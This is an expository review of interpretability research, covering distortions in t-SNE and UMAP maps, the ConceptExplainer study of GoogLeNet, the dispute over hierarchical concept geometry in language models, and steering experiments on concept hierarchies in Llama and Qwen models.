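The fiercest dispute about these maps is in biology, where researchers use them to display cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how much the maps distort the data by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all neighbours in the two lists that appear in only one of them. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 neighbours.

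They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, which directly tests whether neighbouring islands are related. The rankings on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the original data, so the maps preserved the rankings poorly.

Chari and Pachter then trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary and that the maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

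Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures are based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They instead checked whether a cell's neighbours on the map belonged to the same type. A classifier based on those neighbours was right more than 90 per cent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62 per cent of the time with the elephant or PCA. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured some methods, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

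These findings are compatible. Lause and colleagues also found that the maps kept fewer than 40 per cent of each cell's exact neighbours, but the replacements were usually of the same type. An island on a good map is therefore decent evidence of a category, but its position is weak evidence of which other categories are related to it.

The two sides disagree more deeply about what the map should preserve. Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that the original distances are a poor guide and perhaps not worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues would call the higher scores an exaggeration. Exaggeration is the greater worry for someone studying a network, because the network computes with the original representations, not the map.

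### When a thousand runs agree

t-SNE and UMAP both involve random choices, so running either one again can produce a different map. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) measures this effect for UMAP on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs each. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled the maps to match as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences, which varied greatly between datasets. For a dataset of two circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so an analyst who ran UMAP only once could have reported any of several numbers.

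Maps that barely change between runs can also be wrong, so repeating the method cannot show that a pattern is real. The researchers drew random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters. The maps showed dense and sparse patches that were only noise, yet a typical run was almost identical to the median of 1,000 runs.

As remedies, the researchers propose taking the median position of each point across many runs and slightly altering the data before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. Adding 1 or 5 per cent noise reduced the false patches without much effect on the usual measures of quality. Larger changes tended to improve the overall layout but worsen the fine detail.

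They also tried five ways to display the uncertainty:

- a median map, coloured by how far each point moves between runs
- a row of maps ranging from typical to unusual
- ellipses around each point, covering about 39 and 99 per cent of its positions
- lines tracing each point's movement from one run to the next
- a density map of all the runs together, with contours around the areas where points most often land

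The ellipses are probably the most useful display for a map of classes, because a reader could see at once which classes have no stable position. But for the bell-shaped cloud, the ellipses would be small and make the map look more reliable than it is, unless the researcher also altered the data. The researchers did not test any of the displays on viewers.

t-SNE has similar problems. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), it usually preserved neighbours better than UMAP, but adding noise changed the paths on its maps and duplicating outliers changed the clusters.

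### From a picture to a hypothesis

Lause and colleagues defend maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original data by other means. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, give examples from their own research, such as a map of scientific abstracts that revealed clusters of retracted papers nobody had been looking for. A researcher can check this finding without the map by counting how often a retracted paper's nearest neighbours in the original space are also retracted.

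Chari and Pachter had already argued against using maps this way. They said that users cannot tell which features of a map are distortions and so end up exploring the method and the data at once. This is a fair warning, but a false lead does little harm if someone tests it. Missed clusters are harder to guard against, because nobody tests for a group that the map didn't show.

The defence also depends on researchers running the tests. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use such pictures to confirm conclusions as well as to explore.

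*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a better example from research on language models, includes a UMAP map of about 780,000 pieces of text. Each piece is described by one number for every attention head (a component that moves information between words) in a small model. The researchers warn that setting the number of neighbours too low can create misleading clusters. They also measured the conductance of 510 clusters in larger models, using distances between the original vectors. Conductance is roughly the share of a cluster's links that lead outside it. Clusters with low conductance in both the small model and the larger one are unlikely to be products of the map.

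### A map of GoogLeNet's classes

ConceptExplainer is a program that helps people without expertise in deep learning explore an image classifier. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) applied it to GoogLeNet and 143 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, the program averages the representations of all its photographs and places the average on a t-SNE map. To avoid clutter, it merges classes into circles, with larger circles for more classes. A circle looks like a category, and a user who points at it sees the names of the classes inside.

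The program also cuts photographs into patches and groups similar ones into "concepts", such as stripes or car windows. It estimates each concept's influence with TCAV. A linear classifier learns to separate the concept's patches from random ones, which gives a direction in the network's representation. TCAV then calculates, for each photograph of a class, whether a small step in that direction would raise the class's score. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that the step raises the zebra score for 90 per cent of zebra photographs. A meaningless concept should score about 0.5.

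Huang and colleagues illustrate the program through an imaginary user, whose conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Zebras and tigers are similar classes, and so are seven kinds of vehicle | The t-SNE map |
| The network often labels "tiger cat" photographs as tigers | A confusion matrix |
| Some of those photographs really do show tigers | The photographs |
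| Car windows and car sides count towards several vehicle classes | Clusters of patches and their TCAV scores |

Only the first conclusion rests on the map alone. It is plausible, since seven vehicles are unlikely to share a circle by chance. But the user also treats the zebras as related to the tabbies and tiger cats in the next circle, and t-SNE gives little support for that. The 143 classes have only 10,153 pairwise distances, so the program could easily list each class's true nearest neighbours beside the map.

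The conclusion about car windows has better support, because TCAV uses the network's own calculations rather than the map. But TCAV predicts the effect of a small change without making the change to check. The links between classes also depend on how the program clusters the concepts, and clustering returns groups whether or not the data contain any.

An early version also showed the concepts as a map of points. Huang and colleagues replaced the map with a grid of hexagons because the points overlapped and the clusters were hard to select. The grid spaces concepts evenly and draws borders around clusters that were computed separately. Readers therefore can't mistake an empty gap for a finding, though they may still assume that adjacent hexagons are related.

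Ten people evaluated the program, nine of them graduate students in computer science. They examined the concepts behind single classes, compared two similar classes and looked for what seven vehicle classes had in common. They then explored freely, rated the program on seven-point scales and commented as they worked. The ratings were mostly positive. A couple of participants noticed without prompting, from individual photographs rather than the map, that real tigers had been labelled as tiger cats.

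The study measured usability and collected participants' interpretations, but it did not test whether those interpretations were true of GoogLeNet or whether participants could predict its answers. Three participants were puzzled by cases that seemed to contradict the explanations, such as photographs with strong positive concepts that the network still misclassified. The program could not resolve these cases.

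The vehicle task couldn't test the map either, because the researchers gave every participant the same seven classes instead of asking them to find a group. To test the map directly, researchers could ask people which of two classes GoogLeNet more often confuses with a jeep. Half the participants would get the map, and the other half would get a list of each class's nearest neighbours in the original representation.

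## Concept hierarchies in the geometry of language models

A two-dimensional map distorts distances, but researchers can look for a hierarchy without one by measuring lengths and angles in the model's own space. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, do this for language models and make three claims:

- A concept such as "animal" corresponds to a vector.
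- A set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category at each corner.
- The step from "animal" to "bird" is at right angles to "animal".

Critics soon showed that meaningless categories can produce much the same pictures.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It turns the text so far into a representation, x, and each token in its vocabulary has a vector called its unembedding. The dot product of x and a token's unembedding is that token's logit. Unembeddings play the same role as the class weights in an image classifier's last layer, but there are far more of them. Gemma-2B, the small Google model that Park and colleagues mainly study, has about 256,000 unembeddings, each with 2,048 numbers.

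### How a concept becomes a vector

Park and colleagues define a concept by the set of tokens that belong to it. "Bird" is below "animal" in the hierarchy because every bird word is also an animal word. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the model's representation of the context makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal. Adding it must also not affect any concept that can vary independently of "animal", such as whether the text is in English or French.

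In an invented two-dimensional example, all bird words have the vector (2, 1), all mammal words (2, −1) and all tool words (0, 0). The vector (2, 0) can then represent "animal", because adding it to x raises the logit of every bird and mammal word by 4 and leaves those of tool words unchanged. The odds of a bird word against a mammal word stay the same. The step from "animal" to "bird" is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). If bird words had the vector (3, 1) instead, adding (2, 0) would raise their logits by 6 and those of mammal words by only 4, so the vector would mix "animal" with "bird".

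A perfect "animal" vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, so that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues set the vector's length equal to the distance that animal words reach along its direction. From these definitions they prove four relations:

1. "Animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird".
2. "Animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
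3. The difference between "animal" and "plant" is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
4. The step from "organism" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird".

The proof assumes that the vectors exist. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce perfect ones, so the experiments test how closely a real model approximates them.

### Whitening changes the angles

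A language model's outputs don't determine the angles between its token vectors. If we stretch every token vector along one direction and shrink the hidden vector x along that direction by the same factor, the logits stay the same but the angles change. Trees built from an image classifier's last layer have a similar ambiguity.

Park and colleagues settle the matter by whitening the token vectors:

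g = Cov^(−1/2) × (γ − mean of all γ)

Here γ is a token's original vector and Cov is the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary's vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector, then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Suppose the variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which were 37 degrees apart, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate of x by 3 compensates for this. If x was (1, 2), it becomes (3, 2), and the first token's logit is 3 + 2 = 5 both before and after.

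Park and colleagues chose these coordinates because some of them had argued in earlier work that concepts that vary independently should be perpendicular, and that whitening approximately achieves this. When they subtracted the average but did not whiten, the steps from parent to child were no longer perpendicular to the parent.

### Testing 957 concepts

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet and kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Each concept's words include those of every concept below it, so "dog" counts towards both "mammal" and "animal".

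They estimated each vector from a random 70 per cent of the concept's words. Their method, a variant of linear discriminant analysis, finds a direction along which those words have a high average and little spread. They then measured how far the other 30 per cent lay along the vector, on a scale where 1 is a perfect member and 0 an unrelated word. For most concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged about 0.

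This is good evidence that Gemma's last layer contains many of WordNet's categories, because held-out words from a list of unrelated words would have nothing in common with the rest. LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, gave similar results. The method needs concepts made of single tokens, so it cannot place Babe Ruth under "baseball player", as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

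Park and colleagues then measured the cosine between each parent vector and the step from parent to child. Across the noun hierarchy the cosines were close to 0, meaning the two were nearly at right angles, and this result started the dispute.

### Toasters, penguins and random vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on meaningless categories. They asked ChatGPT for five lists of about a hundred unrelated things, one of which begins with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plots for these lists showed polytopes and right angles like those for animals. The researchers also saw these shapes when they plotted the real animal categories after replacing Gemma's unembeddings with random numbers, which contain nothing learned from text.

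The objection is decisive for the polytopes. Park and colleagues define a polytope as the shape whose corners are the category vectors, so any set of categories has one. Each category would also be expected to get its own corner by chance. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points will almost certainly form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, in which no point lies inside the shape formed by the others. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem showing that even with more categories than dimensions, a new category is unlikely to fall inside the shape formed by the others until their number is astronomical.

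The theory also makes the falsifiable prediction that the words in each category should gather at that category's corner. In an online reply to the critics, Park points to this prediction and acknowledges that the real words are slightly dispersed.

The size of the polytope may be more informative than its shape. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the first version of the critique, a reader reports repeating the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is because averaging mostly cancels unrelated directions but preserves a component that all the words share. The mean of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1, for example, has a length of about 0.1.

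### When right angles are automatic

The argument about the right angles is longer, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* divides it into two cases by vocabulary size.

If there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another. Every hierarchy that anyone cares to invent will then satisfy Park's relations exactly. The critics' example has a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes", and call the letter a by itself a "lant". If each letter's vector has length 1, the definition makes the blegg vector the average (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector simply a. Then

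blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = (1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1/3

The dot products blegg · lant and blegg · blegg are equal, so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, and the step from "blegg" to "lant" is perpendicular to "blegg". The critics write the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c. The relation fails for that sum but holds for the average of a, b and c.

Gemma belongs to the second case because it has about 125 tokens for every dimension. Whitening therefore cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular, and the relations are not guaranteed. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosines between them average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.022 for Gemma. Golechha and colleagues conclude that invented hierarchies should satisfy the relations to roughly this accuracy.

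That is true of the second and third relations, which hold approximately for any unrelated vectors, but not of the first. Suppose a parent p and a child c are unrelated vectors of the same length. Then p · (c − p) = 0 − |p|², and since c − p is √2 times as long as p, the cosine is −1/√2, or −0.71. The step from parent to child subtracts p, so it points partly backwards. To get a right angle, the child must contain the parent's vector as a component.

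Shared words can produce that component without any shared meaning. The lant is one of the three bleggs, so its vector is part of the blegg average. Similarly, every mammal word contributes to the "animal" vector, which explains why right angles appeared even with random unembeddings.

### What survived the new controls

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and Park and colleagues added several to the second version of their paper.

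One control replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines moved far from 0, as the calculation for unrelated vectors predicts, so the space's high dimensionality alone cannot explain the result.

Another control shuffled the vectors among the words. "Mammal" might then consist of the vectors for dog, sandwich and running, and "animal" of those three plus France, scientist and diamond. The step from a parent category to its child was still perpendicular to the parent. The critics were therefore right that a right angle in this form of the test is not evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy.

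In the most useful control, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each concept, so some words in the "mammal" sample were missing from the sample for its parent concept, "animal". The cosines stayed near 0 with the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. If animal words share a component, any large sample of them will produce nearly the same "animal" vector.

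A rough calculation shows where this control is strongest. If each vector were a plain average of unrelated word vectors, and the parent had r times as many words as the child, the expected cosine would be

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

This value is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.10 when it has ten times as many. The test therefore separates real structure from shared words best when the child's words make up a large share of the parent's.

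Similarity between siblings is even better evidence, because "bird" and "mammal" have few if any words in common. Gemma's vectors for such siblings were similar, and across the noun hierarchy, concepts close in WordNet tended to have similar vectors. After shuffling, the siblings' vectors were almost perpendicular. The four relations don't require siblings to be similar. In the six-letter example, all four can hold while the vectors for a and b, which are both bleggs, are perpendicular.

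The two groups also disagreed about opposites. Golechha and colleagues plotted words for joy along the "sadness" vector and found them spread around 0, although they expected negative values. Park objected that the plot did not use a "joy" vector, and estimated one from the critics' own word lists. The cosine between "joy" and "sadness" was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for random vectors, so the two are not perpendicular. A positive value is reasonable because text such as "she was overcome with" makes words for both emotions more likely, and the critics report that Park and colleagues made a similar argument by email. The critics remain concerned about steering, which changes a model's output by adding a vector, because subtracting "sadness" may not produce joy if the two vectors don't point in opposite directions.

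### The same pattern in 44 models

Park and colleagues' whitening method applies only to a model's final layer. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) whitened each model's representations directly and averaged them for each concept. They studied 25 vision models and 19 language models, using parent and child concepts from WordNet.

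| Cosine between | True parent | Random concept in place of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Step to the child, and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Step to the child, and step to its sibling | −0.30 | 0.73 |

Unrelated vectors of equal length would also give −0.71. Shang and colleagues found the same relations at every layer, so the right angle is not specific to unembeddings.

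The random concept is a weaker control than separate samples because it removes any shared members and any shared meaning together. But siblings also had a positive cosine with each other, and members they each share with the parent would not explain that.

### How word counts can produce a tree

If the method does not create all of this structure, the model must have learned some of it, and the structure may have a simple source. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that it is enough for related words to appear near each other in text. They measure this for two words, i and j, with

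M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together, and P_i P_j is the probability expected by chance. M is 0 when the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they appear together three times as often as that. It cannot exceed 2.

Nava and Wyart found, using English Wikipedia, that the average M falls steadily as two words get farther apart in WordNet's tree. The curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between them, fits the averages well. It gives 1.97 for a word with itself, then 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01 for words one to four steps apart.

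Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. Earlier research showed that these vectors come approximately from the leading eigenvectors of the table of M values. An eigenvector is a list with one number for each word. Multiplying a list by the table replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using the M values as weights. For an eigenvector, the result is the same list multiplied by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues account for more of the geometry.

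Nava and Wyart's example is a tree of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". One list gives flower 1, tree −1 and every other word 0. Flower and tree are two steps apart, so flower's new number is 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, and tree's is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from flower and tree, so its new number is 0. Bird, for example, is four steps from both, which gives 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. The list is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80.

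Working out the others from the fitted curve gives these four leading eigenvectors.

| Word | First (3.47) | Second (2.71) | Third (1.80) | Fourth (1.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fish | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.71 |

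The first eigenvector depends only on a word's level in the hierarchy. The second separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The plant-animal split has a larger eigenvalue than the finer splits because plant, flower and tree all have the same sign and reinforce one another. The third and fourth eigenvalues are equal, so a computer may return any mixture of those two splits.

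Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits come in this order, from coarse to fine, in any regular tree where M is positive and decreases with distance. The calculation uses only the M values for pairs of words and does not refer to categories or to one word being a kind of another.

### From seven words to Gemma

WordNet is irregular, and individual pairs of words depart from the average curve. To test the theory, Nava and Wyart picked thousands of regular 15-word trees from WordNet. For each tree, they compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the curve with those of two sets of real vectors. One set was computed directly from the Wikipedia counts with the word2vec formula, and the other was Gemma-2B's unembeddings. Because of the ties, they compared the whole space spanned by the leading eigenvectors instead of matching them one by one.

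Both sets matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. Gemma's vectors also did so without whitening, so the coarse-to-fine pattern does not depend on the step the critics blamed for the right angles. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than the shuffled baselines.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park's main test on artificial vectors they built from the fitted curve. The steps from parent to child were again close to perpendicular to the parents, even with separate samples of words, though the results varied more than they did for Gemma. The right angles can therefore arise without a language model.

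This last test is not fully independent, because the artificial vectors depend on distances in WordNet's tree and so contained the hierarchy from the start. Running the same test on vectors from the Wikipedia counts would show whether real text, with its irregularities, is enough to produce the same result.

### An artefact or an inheritance

The two criticisms of Park and colleagues are easy to confuse. One is that the pattern is an artefact, meaning that the method would find it even in a model that had learned nothing. The other is that the pattern is inherited, meaning that the model did learn it, but from simple regularities in the text that a table of word counts also contains. Shuffled and random vectors test for an artefact, while vectors built from word counts test for inheritance.

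| Finding | With shuffled or random vectors | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Categories form a polytope | Remains | Artefact |
| Step to the child is perpendicular, when the parent includes all the child's words | Remains | Artefact |
| Step to the child is perpendicular, with separate samples | Disappears | Learned; the fitted co-occurrence curve also gives it |
| Held-out words match their concept | Disappears | Learned; the fitted curve also gives it |
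| Siblings have similar vectors | Disappears | Learned |
| Splits run from coarse to fine | Much weaker | Learned; Wikipedia counts also give it |

Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence shows that co-occurrence can produce the geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy. It doesn't establish that co-occurrence produced the geometry in Gemma, and they acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover how transformers learn. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same text, but with the bird words in one copy moved into sentences about furniture. If the theory is right, "bird" should be closer to "furniture" in the geometry of the model trained on the altered copy.

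Word counts also cannot explain why Shang and colleagues found right angles in vision models that learned only from images. A similar explanation might work if related things tend to look alike. Visual similarity is also the simplest explanation for the class trees that researchers draw from image classifiers' errors.

A model's later computation may still depend on an inherited structure, and only interventions can show whether it does. But inheritance makes the tree less useful for deciding which model to trust, because models that learn from similar text should end up with similar trees. The evidence so far supports this. After rotating one language model's space to line up with another's, Shang and colleagues found that corresponding steps between concepts in the two models had an average cosine of 0.91. A sensible tree of animals and plants is therefore likely to appear in both reliable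 and unreliable models.

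## Whether language models use the hierarchies they encode

Gemma probably did learn much of the hierarchy in its word vectors, but a model can encode a structure that its later calculations don't use. Suppose a layer gives each word two numbers. The first helps determine the next word, and the second is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. If the next layer multiplies the second number by zero, a linear probe on these numbers can still tell animals from vehicles perfectly, but the distinction doesn't affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing.

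An intervention would reveal this, because switching the second number from +1 to −1 would not change the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an influential kind of intervention called amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model needed the information. The removal has to be complete, because otherwise the model may use what remains. It also has to be selective, because otherwise damage to something else could explain the change.

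### From Tokyo to Japan and back

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues read hierarchies from language models and intervene on them. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), treats the step from a child concept to its parent as a linear map.

1. They ask the model for Tokyo's parent. They record its representation of the last token of "Tokyo" in a middle layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B) and its representation of "Japan" in a later one (layer 21).
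2. They estimate a map of the form parent ≈ W × child + b. The matrix W records how much each number in the later representation changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly, averaged over eight examples.
3. They run the map backwards. Subtracting b from the representation of "Japan" and applying the inverse of W gives a vector that they can compare with the representations of cities. They average such vectors over the examples and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction for "part of Japan".

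A full inverse would magnify noise. If W shrinks one direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse stretches it a hundredfold. The researchers therefore keep only the strongest directions, 160 of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.

To read Tokyo's parent, they take the dot product of Tokyo's representation with each country's direction and choose the largest. To steer the model from Japan to France, they change the representation h of Tokyo's last token at every layer:

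new h = h + β × |h| × (France direction − Japan direction)

For Llama 3.1 8B, β is 0.085. If the two directions are perpendicular, their difference has length √2, so the edit at each layer is about 12 per cent as long as the representation. The edit succeeds if the model then gives France a higher probability than Japan.

Sakata and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only the pairs that a model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, and fitted 12 maps, one for each domain and level. They also tested the maps on parts of each tree that they had not used for fitting. For example, they fitted the location maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on places in Asia and Africa. The maps therefore can't have memorised the test pairs, although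 the direction for Japan still comes from the model's representation of "Japan".

### Results and controls

This table gives the averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B. The second method trains a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, and the third averages the representations of a parent's children.

| Source of the direction | Reading accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
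| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average of the children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random, same length | not applicable | 0.0014 |

Edits along random directions succeeded less than 1.4 per cent of the time in all four models, compared with 35 to 57 per cent for LHE, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result. But this is a weak control, because a random direction among 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. The other two methods provide a stronger comparison, since their directions also carry information about the parent.

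The second control shuffled the parent labels of the test items so that every child had a wrong parent. Reading accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018. This drop shows little because the researchers shuffled the labels after fitting the maps. A method that finds the true parent 75 per cent of the time can match a wrong one at most 25 per cent of the time, and its mistakes will rarely match the wrong parent assigned to that child. To learn what the method finds where there is no hierarchy, the researchers would have to fit the maps and directions to shuffled pairs too. The results on unseen parts of the trees are better evidence than this control.

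The edits were fairly selective. The researchers tested this by applying each one to an item with a different parent, as if using the Japan-to-France edit on a city in Kenya. In Llama 3.1 8B, LHE edits made 21 per cent of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 19 per cent for the SVM and 6 per cent for simple averages.

Steering success is also a lenient measure, because it only requires France to rank above Japan, even if a third country ranks above both. A separate test replaced the direct parent with another from the same larger group. The new parent ranked first among all the choices in 31 to 38 per cent of queries, up from less than 2 per cent before the edit.

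### Easy to read but hard to steer

Reading and steering gave very different results in some cases. This comparison uses only items that all four models had answered correctly.

| Model | Organisms: reading | Organisms: steering | Research topics: reading | Research topics: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
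| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

A tree of organisms drawn from Qwen3 14B's representations would look about as accurate as one from Qwen3 8B, and probably more accurate than one from Llama 3.1 8B. But the trees would not show that the same kind of edit works four times as often in Llama 3.1 8B as in Qwen3 14B.

Steering success also depends on the prompt, so the evidence from Qwen3 14B does not establish that it stores the hierarchy of organisms without using it. The main prompt was a multiple-choice question. Replacing it with a list of short sentences for the model to continue, such as one stating that a city is part of a country, raised average steering success in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.56 to 0.80, but raised reading accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.79. On research topics, steering success in the three smaller models rose from 0.17–0.33 to 0.34–0.60, each measured on its own test items.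 The poor results for research topics are therefore partly due to the prompt.

Using one map across domains also hurt steering more than reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for every domain and level still read the correct parent 66 per cent of the time, but steering success dropped to 36 per cent. Maps fitted to one domain often read another reasonably well but steered it badly, and for some pairs of domains steering almost never worked. The directions that affect the answer thus seem to differ between, say, places and people, even where one map can read both.

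### Moving Tokyo to France

A stricter test is whether editing the direct parent has the right effect on the levels above it. If an edit changes Tokyo's country from Japan to China, the model should still place Tokyo in Eastern Asia and Asia. If the edit changes it to France, the model should place Tokyo in Western Europe and Europe. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct-parent direction and then asked the model about each level separately, with eight examples in the prompt to show which level they wanted.

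In one successful case, they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. The next table gives the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The "grandparent" is the level above the direct parent. The first two columns of rates are for moves to a new parent under the same grandparent, and the last two are for moves to a new parent under a different grandparent.

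| Domain | Items | Same grandparent: parent changed | Same grandparent: grandparent kept | New grandparent: parent changed | New grandparent: grandparent changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 361 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 250 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| People | 28 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Organisations | 40 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Organisms | 55 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

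The high rates for keeping the grandparent are weak evidence, because an edit that does nothing also keeps it. The rates for changing the grandparent are more informative, because they were near zero in most cases without an edit.

Organisms gave the most consistent results. For people, oddly, the edit usually changed the grandparent, which it had not targeted, but not the direct parent. Of 28 people, the model adopted the new direct parent for about one and the new grandparent for about 20. In at least 19 cases, then, it adopted only the new grandparent, so it might, for example, have preferred "scientist" to "athlete" while still preferring "baseball player" to "physicist". For places moved to a different continent, success also rose with each level, from 30 per cent for the country to 56 for the region and 63 for the continent.

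If the model worked out the grandparent from the parent, the grandparent couldn't change so often while the parent stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that the edit acts on both levels at once. In Gemma's geometry, the vector for a child concept contains its parent's vector as a component. If the same is true here, the direction for "physicist" contains a "scientist" component and the direction for "baseball player" contains an "athlete" component. Subtracting the "baseball player" direction from the "physicist" direction then pushes the model directly from athlete to scientist. When both occupations belong to the same group, the shared component cancels and the grandparent stays the same. The results therefore support a hierarchical arrangement of the directions, but not a calculation that works out each level from the one below. Sakata and colleagues don't claim to have found such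 a calculation.

The same test suggests another explanation for Qwen3 14B's poor score on organisms. The edit changed the direct parent in 82 per cent of cases when the new parent was under the same grandparent, but in only 2 per cent when the grandparent was also new. Moves to a new grandparent also succeeded less often in every other combination of model and domain. Making a panther look like another kind of mammal leaves most of what the model represents about panthers intact, whereas making it look like a kind of bird conflicts with much more. If the main test included many moves to a new grandparent, its score of 0.12 could reflect the difficulty of those moves rather than a failure to use the hierarchy.

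### What an edit can show

Across all five domains, Llama 3.1 8B made 1,400 of the 4,035 changes that the new hierarchy required. In 2,272 of the 2,635 failures, the edit left its top answer unchanged. This could mean that the model doesn't use the direction, that the edit was too weak, or that the researchers had found the wrong direction.

The last possibility is serious because the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two kinds of direction for three concepts in three models and advises against steering with a probe's direction without first checking how well it works. Researchers who had tried only the SVM on Llama 3.1 8B would have measured a steering success of 0.35 instead of 0.56. Some concepts may also be beyond the reach of any linear intervention, according to a theoretical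 account cited in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026).

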